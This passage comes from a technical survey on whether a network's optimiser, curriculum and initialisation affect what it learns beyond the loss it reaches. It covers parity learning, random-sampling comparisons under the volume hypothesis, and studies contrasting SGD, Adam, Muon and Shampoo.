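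The argument about searching among many sets does not cover the product of all d coordinates, where there is only one candidate set, but training fails there too. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain why for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A network with k + 1 such units can compute the parity of k coordinates exactly. But at almost all random weights the gradient is exponentially small in k, so in their version of gradient descent, which adds a little noise to each step, the weights move almost at random. The theorem's constants are loose, so for a run of 1,000 steps it guarantees failure only when more than about 124 coordinates are relevant, although real training fails on much smaller parities.

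Gradient descent can fail to learn parities even without the kind of bad valley in the loss surface that Pascanu and colleagues describe. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different model, a tree of small tensors, and proves that no spurious local minima of minimum norm block the way to parity. Although a downhill path exists, gradient descent can't learn parities in a feasible number of steps. This failure doesn't extend to every possible network. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier constructions in which a very contrived architecture and initialisation make SGD carry out Gaussian elimination.

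### Why biased examples help

Now suppose that the coordinates are still independent but each has mean m, so that +1 is more common than −1 when m is positive. The average of the parity is mᵏ. Multiplying the parity by a relevant coordinate xᵢ removes that coordinate from the product, because xᵢ² = 1, and the average of what remains is mᵏ⁻¹. The covariance is therefore

mᵏ⁻¹ − m · mᵏ = mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²)

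An irrelevant coordinate has zero covariance with the answer. With k = 10 and m = 0.9, each relevant coordinate has a covariance of about 0.074, which a thousand examples are enough to distinguish from zero. The covariance falls to about 0.0015 at m = 0.5 and to zero at m = 0. The bias therefore has to be strong, and it has to be stronger for larger k.

Biased examples alone aren't enough. With m = 0.9 and d = 100, a typical biased input has about five coordinates equal to −1, and inputs with fifty, the average for uniform inputs, practically never occur. Cornacchia and Mossel found that ordinary networks trained only on biased inputs reached zero training loss but still made errors on uniform ones. They therefore trained first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. They proved that two-layer networks trained this way learn parities with an amount of computation polynomial in d, even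 when k is large. In the proof, a single gradient step on a large biased batch identifies the relevant coordinates, and the second layer then learns from uniform inputs.

In their experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learned a parity of 20 coordinates out of 100 within 16,000 epochs when the first stage used a mean of 0.95. Without the first stage, it was still at chance after 25,000 epochs. The error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout the first stage and dropped quickly once the uniform stage began. The first stage therefore changed how the network responded to later training on uniform inputs, even though it had not made the network more accurate on them.

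This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the examples, because the network without a first stage never received any biased inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel say their method is limited because it needs labelled examples with whatever bias is wanted, whereas in practice the dataset is usually fixed.

### The same examples in a different order

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes the difference in data by having both procedures draw on one mixture, in which a small share ρ of the examples is biased and the rest are uniform. Standard training shuffles all the examples together. Curriculum training starts with only the inputs that have few −1s, then uses the full mixture. Selecting those inputs requires only counting −1s, so it uses no knowledge of S.

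If ρ is below about d⁻⁴ and k is a fixed number of at least 6, the curriculum learns the parity in about d steps, while shuffled training needs at least about d². The two halves of the result rest on different assumptions:

| | Curriculum succeeds | Shuffled training needs more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers of ReLU type, with a convenient initialisation | Any fully connected network of similar size, with an initialisation that treats all inputs alike |
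| Loss | Covariance loss, a relative of the usual hinge loss | Any loss with a gradient almost everywhere |
| Training | First layer, then second; bounded step sizes; with or without added noise | Noisy gradients only; any step sizes |

Nobody has a technique for proving a matching lower bound for SGD without added noise. The conditions are also extreme. At d = 100, a share of d⁻⁴ is one biased example in a hundred million, and the lower bound assumes batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, or 10¹⁶.

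The experiments used a more ordinary setup. SGD on the squared loss trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers together, and the target was a parity of 5 coordinates out of 100. Shuffled training needed more steps as ρ fell, while the number of steps needed with the curriculum hardly depended on ρ. When half the examples were biased, putting them first did harm.

A second experiment used a curriculum with many more stages. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained a network on the product of 30 coordinates, starting with inputs that contain at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. On the first set of inputs, the parity equals a linear function:

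x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₀ − 29

This gives +1 when every coordinate is +1, and −1 when exactly one is −1. Gradient descent learns linear functions easily, and each later stage requires only slightly more complicated terms. With the same training set and settings but no curriculum, the network did not learn the parity at any training set size tried, up to 100,000 examples. The early stages can't have contained many examples, since a uniform sample of 100,000 inputs has only about 16 with five or fewer −1s.

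### Which version of the claim fails

Noise-free examples of a parity determine which parity it is, and a two-layer network can express it, so when training still fails, the training procedure is the cause. The strong claim that any competent procedure reaches the same result is therefore false for training runs that anyone could carry out.

A defender can still appeal to the condition of "enough time". The theorem about the mixture compares d steps with d² steps, so it alone shows only a difference in speed. In the experiments, shuffled training eventually learned the parity of 5 coordinates, and a million examples were enough even when all of them were uniform. But if training time grows like d to a power proportional to k, "enough time" for 20 relevant coordinates out of 100 may be longer than any computer will ever run. A claim that holds only with "enough time" doesn't help predict what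 a real model will learn.

The theorems don't refute the view that the training procedure matters only through the loss it reaches. A network that hasn't learned the parity does no better than guessing, so its loss is higher than that of a network that has learned it.

Abbe and colleagues also trained networks on fixed datasets from the mixture, with 10,000 to a million examples, with and without the curriculum, until the training loss fell below 0.01. For some dataset sizes, only the network trained with the curriculum was then accurate on new examples. The other had fitted its training set without learning the rule. The two networks matched in training loss but differed in capability, which contradicts the loss-only version if "loss" means training loss. The result is consistent with that version if "loss" means loss on new examples from the same distribution, because the networks differed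 in that too. Training stopped at the 0.01 threshold, so these runs don't rule out a late switch to the general rule, as in grokking.

### Order or proportions

More recent theory suggests that it is often enough to include easy examples in the data, without presenting them first. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network by ordinary SGD on a parity of 25 coordinates out of 50. Half the examples were biased, with a mean of 0.96, and half were uniform, all shuffled together. After a million steps the network had learned the parity on uniform inputs, even with some labels wrong. Training only on uniform inputs failed, and training only on biased inputs gave a network that worked only on biased inputs.

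This is compatible with the result about the fixed mixture because the share of biased examples is so different. In a batch of 64, a share of one half supplies about 32 biased examples at every step. A share of one in 10,000 supplies about one every 156 batches, and the uniform examples outweigh it. Putting the biased examples first temporarily raises their share. If the dataset already contains plenty of them, their order matters little, which favours Betker's emphasis on data.

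Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a task closer to language in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their task chains together lookups, some in the input and some in hidden tables that the model has to learn. In their example, the model is told that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked when John plays. It must supply the missing fact that quarterbacks play football. If the training data contain only chains of k such rounds, any method in the broad class that includes idealised gradient descent needs resources exponential in k. Training on short chains first reduces this to a polynomial, and so does mixing all lengths from the start. In the mixture, a layer of the transformer gets almost no gradient until the layer below it has learned the shorter chains, so the layers learn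 in order of difficulty even though the examples are not ordered. The proof uses a simplified transformer, but a standard one trained with Adam also learned four-round chains from a mixture and failed when trained only on four-round chains.

Training with a curriculum and training on a mixture of examples may produce different models even when both succeed. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) taught transformers to keep a running total in modular arithmetic, with the intermediate totals written out. The curriculum gradually removed the written steps, while the mixture contained examples with all numbers of steps. Both methods produced models that could answer directly. But when allowed to write out every step, the model trained on the mixture could do better on unusual inputs, probably because the curriculum ends with examples that have no written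 steps, so the model trained on it loses the skill of writing them. The models weren't compared at matched loss, and the mixture's examples also specified how long the answer should be.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences generated by several rules. In some settings, the models failed to generalise when trained on all the rules together but succeeded when the rules were added one at a time, with up to 5 rules for two-layer models and 10 for four-layer models. Accuracy on the old rules fell at first when each new rule was added, then recovered.

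### How far parities resemble natural tasks

Theorists chose parities because knowing only some of the relevant coordinates does not help predict the label, whereas in most natural tasks partial information does help. A photograph of a truck contains wheels, edges and colours that each correlate a little with the label, so the gradient is informative from the start. The experiments on the fixed mixture included sums of two parities. The curriculum helped when the simpler parity had five coordinates, but hardly at all when it had only two, since shuffled training can learn a two-coordinate parity without the curriculum.

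*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) finds that gradients are as weak for any class of almost pairwise independent target functions as they are for parities, whatever the standard architecture or loss, unless someone tunes the input distribution carefully. Its main practical example comes from cryptography, where designers want the answer to be unrelated to any simple feature of the input. Among everyday tasks, the closest case is probably multi-step reasoning in which only the final answer appears in the data. Ordinary text usually also includes shorter chains of reasoning and worked steps, so a language model may get its easy examples without a curriculum. Experiments that reorder the training text of language models test this directly.

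Larger networks may also gain less from a curriculum. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) cites a theoretical study in which excess weights reduced the benefit of a curriculum on a simple classification problem. This finding fits Betker's condition that the network be large enough.

Finally, a curriculum has to suit the target function. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal one parity when the input has few +1s and a different parity when it has many. Training first on inputs with few +1s teaches the network the wrong set of coordinates. They proved that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this kind.

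## Networks found by random sampling instead of gradient descent

Gradient descent does badly on parities, but on most natural data it finds solutions that generalise well. The common explanation is that the optimiser favours these solutions. Another possibility is that most parameter settings that fit the training data generalise well, so almost any method of fitting the data would find one that does.

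Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, replaced the optimiser with a guess-and-check method, which draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it labels all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. If the networks it keeps generalise as well as trained ones, the architecture and the data are enough to explain generalisation, and the optimiser only saves time. The volume hypothesis holds that they do, because weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well occupy much more volume than those that fit it and generalise badly. Solutions that generalise badly do exist, since Chiang and colleagues found that their network, with over 10,000 weights, could label every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong.

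In the two-weight model from earlier, random sampling and gradient descent agree exactly. The weights have to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Suppose we draw both from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs that come very close to satisfying the equation. Their predictions on the input (2, −1) average 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Gradient descent from starting weights drawn from the same distribution gives the same spread of predictions, because it moves the weights only along (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Sign descent from the same starting weights doesn't match random sampling, since its predictions average 5/3.

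### The probability of reaching each function

For real networks, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that makes no errors on a training set S:

- P_B(f | S) is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they make no errors on S.
- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights and normally stopping as soon as it makes no errors on S, ends at f.

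A function here means a list of labels for a small test set of 50 or 100 inputs, each with two possible labels. With 100 test images there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists, and a large enough network can fit the training set and still produce any of them.

They estimated P_SGD by training between 10,000 and a million networks and counting how often each function appeared. Guess-and-check would have taken far too long on training sets of this size, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. As layers get wider, the outputs of networks with random weights on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, which one can calculate from the architecture. With squared error as the loss, standard algebra then gives the distribution of outputs on the test images given the training labels, and one can sample from it directly. Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, requires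 a further approximation.

In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 training images from MNIST, a standard image dataset. SGD misclassified an average of 1.88% of the 100 test images across a million runs, and the Gaussian process misclassified an average of 1.61% across a million draws. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the total probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. For each method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability, and the probabilities that the two methods gave such a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

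A factor of ten is small here because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. If one function occupies 10²⁰ times as much volume as another, an optimiser would have to favour the smaller region by more than that factor to reach it more often. The agreement also held, though less precisely, for clothing photographs, film reviews and radar measurements, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD.

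The agreement between the two methods is less surprising than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for single images gave a good estimate of the probability of several errors together. The two methods therefore agree over 10³⁰ functions largely because they have similar error rates on each of about a hundred images of digits.

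Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences second-order effects. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches lowered the average error instead. Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps and infinitely wide layers, never found a group of functions that SGD found about a third of the time.

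The gap between the optimiser and the sampler was much larger with noisy labels. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the optimiser's error averaged 13.4% and the sampler's 5.8%. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the sampler's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. They attribute this to noise making the volumes of different functions more equal, which leaves more room for the optimiser's own biases to affect the result.

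A change in batch size that more than doubles the error rate would matter to anyone using the network. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order because they treat why large networks generalise at all as a separate question from how tuning improves them. Their evidence is about the first question, and it depends on the Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers. They mention another study that sampled finite-width networks by a different method and found larger differences from SGD.

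### Guessing the weights of real networks

Chiang and colleagues avoided that approximation by guessing weights directly, which limited them to training sets of 2 to 32 images. They used LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

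That result depends on comparing guessed and trained networks only within narrow bands of normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer before measuring the loss, because larger weights alone can lower the loss of a network that already fits its examples. In a talk on the work, they said that SGD would do much better without the bands, since most guessed networks have higher losses. Taken at face value, this supports the loss-only version of the claim but not the strong version, because SGD and guessing reach different losses. Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, using searches that repeatedly adjust the best network found so far. Accuracy was again similar to SGD's, but they acknowledge that such searches don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

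*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reports that even the earlier study's result within loss bands depended on an unusual initialisation. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 by guess-and-check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, its networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. When it started from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, the average rose to 96.3%. Using smaller weights made no real difference to the guessed networks, because the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect which label a ReLU network chooses.

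Large initial weights produce large outputs, so once the network labels every example correctly, its loss is already low and the gradient is tiny. SGD then practically stops, with some examples still close to the boundary between the classes. Both sets of runs made 60 passes through the data and reached zero training error, which weakens a possible defence of the strong version, that the runs with large initial weights hadn't trained for long enough.

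In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the examples. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level of ordinary SGD. SGD could therefore reach better solutions from the guessed ones, and those better solutions must occupy a small share of the volume, since guessing so rarely found them. Networks that stopped training after a single pass through the data had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, but were more accurate at the same normalised loss. This is evidence against the loss-only version, although the comparison depends on how the losses are normalised. Peleg and Hein showed that Chiang's conclusion about wider networks reverses under a different normalisation that they consider more accurate.

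They then varied the size of the network and measured test accuracy without loss bands. Widening the layers made SGD's networks more accurate but generally didn't change the accuracy of guessed networks, so they attribute the improvement to SGD. Adding layers made guessed networks less accurate, while SGD's networks either got worse too or stayed the same. They attribute this drop in accuracy to the architecture, at least for training sets of 32 images or fewer.

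### How the gap changes with more data

The training sets in these studies differ in size by a factor of several hundred, which may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined training sets of intermediate size. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a technique from statistical physics, and networks whose weights could be only +1 or −1, so that volume could be measured by counting weight settings.

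The algorithm moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time and records how often it has visited each combination of training and test accuracy. The more often it has visited a combination, the less likely it is to accept a move there. Once the visits are evenly spread, the size of this penalty for each combination shows how many networks have it. For networks with about 76,000 weights or more, the longest runs took nearly four weeks. The table covers the smallest of the three architectures. It compares the test accuracy, in per cent, of a typical network that fits all the training images with the average for gradient descent on the whole training set.

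| Training images | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Random sampling does far better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among the ten classes, even with three images per class. With more training images, gradient descent's lead in accuracy shrinks from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. The other two architectures mostly follow the same pattern. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that with more data, the accuracies of networks that fit the training set fall in a narrow range closer to what gradient descent achieves.

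The sampled and trained networks converge less uniformly than the differences in percentage points suggest. On MNIST, the sampled network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These figures don't guarantee that the gap will close.

With still more data, random sampling may even find networks that generalize better than those SGD finds. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes for networks with continuous weights and found that the solutions with the most volume generally did better than those SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling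 agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

### Counting the networks that generalise

Why should a random network that fits the data generalise at all? Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a counting argument for ReLU networks with W units per layer and D layers. They draw the weights uniformly from all settings between −M and M that fit n training examples to within a tolerance τ. They assume that a smaller network, w units wide and d layers deep, computes the true rule to within τ/2. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is off by more than τ is then at most of order

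wdWD / n

leaving out logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The argument starts with a copy of the small network inside the large one. In each layer, w units carry out the small network's computation. The other W − w units get strongly negative biases and very small weights from the working units, so their output is always zero. The weights out of these units therefore have no effect and can take any value, so only about wW of the W² weights between two layers are constrained.

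Madhow and Wang let each constrained weight vary within an interval narrow enough to keep the output within τ/2 of the small network's. Exact copies of the small network would have no volume, since each of these weights would have to equal one particular number. The networks with weights in these intervals all fit the data. If the narrowest interval is 1/q of the full range, they fill at least about q^(−wWD) of the whole weight space.

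Now take any network that is wrong on more than a share t of new inputs. It fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). On average, then, bad networks that happen to fit the data fill at most e^(−tn) of the weight space. Dividing this by the volume of the good networks bounds the probability that a random fitting network is bad:

q^(wWD) · e^(−tn) = exp(wWD ln q − tn)

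This becomes tiny once t is somewhat larger than wWD ln q / n. The factor d in the final result comes from ln q. Each layer can magnify the effect of small changes to the weights, so a deeper small network needs narrower intervals.

Suppose the large network has 10 layers of 1,000 units, and a network with 2 layers of 5 units would be enough. Then wdWD is 100,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee becomes informative at a little over 100,000 examples, far fewer than the number of weights. The proof does not rely on any property of an optimiser.

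The result still holds when some labels are wrong. If an adversary alters m of the n labels by a bounded amount, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d / n, provided the network is wide enough and M is large enough. In the proof, Madhow and Wang attach extra units to the small network that add a narrow spike at each corrupted example. The enlarged network fits the wrong labels and is still right almost everywhere else, and the same counting argument applies to it. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the error is of order Wε for a suitable depth and dataset size. This guarantee is weak for wide networks, since with 1,000 units per layer it is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

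Even without noise, the bound grows with W, so for any fixed dataset it becomes useless if the network is wide enough. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess-and-check fails in matrix factorisation as width increases without limit. In matrix factorisation, the model is a product of weight matrices, and the task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information. For example, in a two-by-two table where one row is a multiple of the other, if the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6.

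When the layer between two random matrices is very wide, every entry of their product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave like independent random numbers. Keeping only the draws with three correct entries therefore gives no information about the fourth, so guess-and-check does no better than chance, whereas gradient descent tends to favour tables with simple structure. But when many random matrices are multiplied together, a single direction dominates the product, so its rows become nearly proportional and the missing entry lands near 6. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check improves with depth for this reason.

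The experiments on images don't follow these trends. In Peleg and Hein's study, guessed networks got worse with depth and were mostly unaffected by width. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and depth had mixed effects. The quality of a typical network that fits the training data seems to depend on the architecture and the dataset.

Madhow and Wang's theorem also implies that random sampling can outperform gradient descent. A small ReLU network can compute a parity, so a random network that fitted enough examples of one would be right on most new inputs. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. As the previous section explained, gradient training on uniform examples fails on large parities. In that case, the volume hypothesis is true of the networks that fit the data but gives no information about the network that training produces.

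### From small experiments to large models

Guess-and-check is impractical beyond tiny training sets. A random labelling of 32 examples with two classes is correct about once in four billion attempts, and each further example doubles the number of attempts needed. The odds are far worse for a language model, even a very small one such as Pythia 31M, which has 31 million weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that its random initialisation has about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of producing a network within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained one.

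For larger networks, one can estimate the volume around a network that has already been trained. Scherlis and Belrose did this for two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of them deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images while still fitting its training data. The region of similar behaviour around that network was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the method often underestimates volumes by an unknown amount, and it measures only the region around one network, so a bad function could still have many small regions elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which the probability that training produces a network is exactly proportional to the network's volume, is probably false for real networks. They find weaker forms plausible, such as one in which volume determines which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches,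 but not where in that region it ends up.

All these comparisons use test inputs from the same source as the training data, and most compare average accuracy. In Hubinger's example of coloured shapes, sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data. A sampler that chose each rule half the time and an optimiser that always chose colour would have the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but would often disagree on images with the colours swapped. Mingard and colleagues compared whole functions, but on at most 100 inputs, and they note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required. Such a test would almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000.

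Both sides of the debate can cite this work. Randomly sampled networks generalise far better than chance, so the optimiser isn't needed to explain why large networks generalise at all. But for a given architecture and dataset, the choice of optimiser and initialisation can move test accuracy from 83% to 96% at zero training error. The first finding supports Betker's side less than it might seem to, because the volume hypothesis attributes the bias towards good solutions to the architecture, which Betker also thought unimportant.

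## Small networks trained with different optimisers

Guess-and-check does not use gradient training. A more practical test is to keep gradient training and change the optimiser. This takes little compute in small networks, and researchers can also work out how some of these networks compute their answers once trained.

### From a gradient to a step

A layer's weights form a matrix, so their gradient is a matrix too. Suppose its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns that act in directions at right angles to each other, and the strength of each pattern is a singular value. This gradient is 3A + B, where A has ½ in every position and B has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

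SGD uses the gradient unchanged, so it moves three times as far along A as along B. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of that entry's size, so its first step depends only on the signs of the entries. All four are positive here, so that step is along A, with no B component. Muon sets every non-zero singular value of the gradient to 1, so its step is A + B.

Shampoo keeps running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix. The first sum records how the rows of G vary together, and the second records how the columns do. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on the left by the inverse fourth root of the first sum and on the right by the inverse fourth root of the second. On the first step this gives the same update as Muon, but later the sums also contain old gradients, so the two optimisers' updates differ.

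| Optimiser | Rows of the step | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo, first step | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) use full Muon in some experiments and a simplification called Spectral GD in others. Spectral GD sets the singular values of the current gradient to exactly 1. Full Muon does this only approximately, and applies it to a running sum of recent gradients (momentum).

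### One component at a time, or all at once

Their theory starts with a two-layer network that has no non-linear step. It predicts VUx from an input x, where U and V are the two layers' weight matrices, so all it can learn is the single matrix VU. The matrix that fits the data best has singular values of its own, and training has to build up each of these components from almost nothing. If s is a component's final strength and σ its strength so far, gradient descent with tiny steps gives

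dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, which start near zero. A component therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate that depends on s, and a strong component can finish before a weak one has got going. Spectral GD discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its directions, so all components grow together until each reaches its limit:

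σ = min(t², s)

Take two components with final strengths 4 and 1. If gradient descent starts both at 0.001, then at time 2 it has learned 3.998 of the first and only 0.05 of the second. Spectral GD has both at 1 by time 1. The weaker component is then finished, and the stronger one goes on to reach 4 at time 2. (The two clocks aren't comparable, since they depend on the learning rates. Only the order is.)

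The loss hardly moves between the learning of one component and the next under gradient descent, because the weights are near a saddle point, where the slope is almost zero although the loss can still fall in some direction. Spectral GD doesn't pass through these points, and Dragutinović and colleagues think this is why it is fast. They credit the result about Spectral GD to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tiny initial weights that already line up with the components.

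In this model both methods end at the same matrix, so the optimiser changes only the route to it. The order of learning can affect the outcome only if several solutions fit the data and what the network learns early makes one of them easier to reach.

Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Attention consists of several units called heads, which gradient descent brings into use one after another and Spectral GD trains all at once. In a simulation with 20 heads and only two components to learn, gradient descent activated as many heads as the task needed, while Spectral GD activated all of them.

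### A digit and a pixel

To see whether this carries over to a non-linear network, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. Each image also had one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so the network could classify the training images by the handwriting or by the pixel, much as in Hubinger's example of coloured shapes. The optimisers were SGD with momentum and full Muon.

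The networks were tested on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwriting, so the two rules gave different answers. By the end of training, the SGD network's answers matched the handwriting more often than the pixel, and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. Extending the runs from 10 to 100 passes through the data didn't change this. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could recover both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer of either network. Both networks had thus learned both features but differed in how much each one affected their answers.

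Which optimiser did better depended on the brightness of the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. This agrees with the theory, in which SGD learns the strongest feature first. If the handwriting is the stronger feature, SGD learns the pixel later, which helps, but if the pixel is stronger, a network trained with SGD comes to depend on it, while one trained with Muon at least learns the handwriting at the same time. Earlier studies had concluded that SGD's bias towards simple features makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain a misleading shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam, like Muon, can do worse than SGD.

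The comparison of peaks makes every optimiser look better than it would in practice, since it uses the point in training when the network did best on pixel-free images. Someone who had only images with the pixel wouldn't know when to stop. Muon's settings also included a weight decay of 0.1, so the update rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Pairings that never occurred in training

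The next experiment comes closer to a matched-loss comparison. The network has seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain has its own linear encoding layer, each output domain has its own linear decoding layer, and all of them share one hidden layer. The network must map each of four numbers to a particular output vector. Each input domain represents the four numbers with its own set of vectors, but the correct output for a given number is the same in every output domain.

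The network is trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output domains, two for each input domain. It could learn one shared code for the four numbers, which would work for every pairing, but its hidden layer is also large enough for it to memorise each pairing separately.

The network trained with SGD and the one trained with Spectral GD both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right outputs on the 35 pairings left out of training. Its hidden layer had about four strong components, as many as the task requires, while the Spectral GD network's hidden layer had many more.

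Gradient size again explains the result. Every training pairing adds to the gradient of a shared code, but only one adds to the gradient of a memorised pairing. Under gradient descent, the shared code therefore grows exponentially faster, and the network learns it. Spectral GD makes all directions grow at the same rate, so chance features of the initial weights can determine whether the network learns the shared code or memorises the pairings.

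This result is stronger evidence against the loss-only version of the claim than the parity experiments with fixed datasets, where the networks matched only in training loss. Here, the 14 pairings and four numbers give 56 possible examples, and training covers all of them, so there are no new examples from the same source on which the losses could differ. The unseen pairings are a clearly specified task that only one of the networks can do. A defender of Betker could still reply that the data never determined how to handle them. The network is also linear, and the experiment used the simplified version of Muon, not the full optimiser.

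In another test, small transformers learned to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training data contained skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test was a skip of −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as the skip of 2. The one trained with full Muon predicted it badly, and those trained with Adam and AdamW also failed.

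Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the setup, and some of the variations undercut the result. SGD kept its advantage with three or four heads per layer, and when they withheld a skip of −1 instead. It stopped generalising when they made any one of these changes:

- they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use;
- they added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network;
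- they added the non-linear layers that normally follow attention;
- they reduced the size of each head from 12 to 8 or 4.

The first three are standard in language models. SGD's advantage in this experiment therefore also depends on the architecture and the loss, and it disappears as the toy network becomes more like a real model.

Muon still failed on the unseen skip with several curricula that ordered the data to introduce the skips in stages. AdamW did better on that skip when a schedule switched on the weights one head at a time, and the parts of each head in turn. This supports the idea that gradual learning matters, although the benefit varied a lot with the learning rate.

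### Shampoo, forgetting and curvature

In their position paper, Pascanu and colleagues measured a different property: how much a network forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of the handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Over ten random seeds, they compared Shampoo, AdamW and SGD, starting from identical weights and using the same batch size but separately tuned settings. They stopped training on each task when its test error was lowest.

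At the end of training, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks. Because every optimiser was allowed to reach its own best result on each task, Pascanu and colleagues attribute the advantage to less forgetting. The Shampoo networks' representations also had a lower effective rank, meaning their activity varied mainly along fewer directions.

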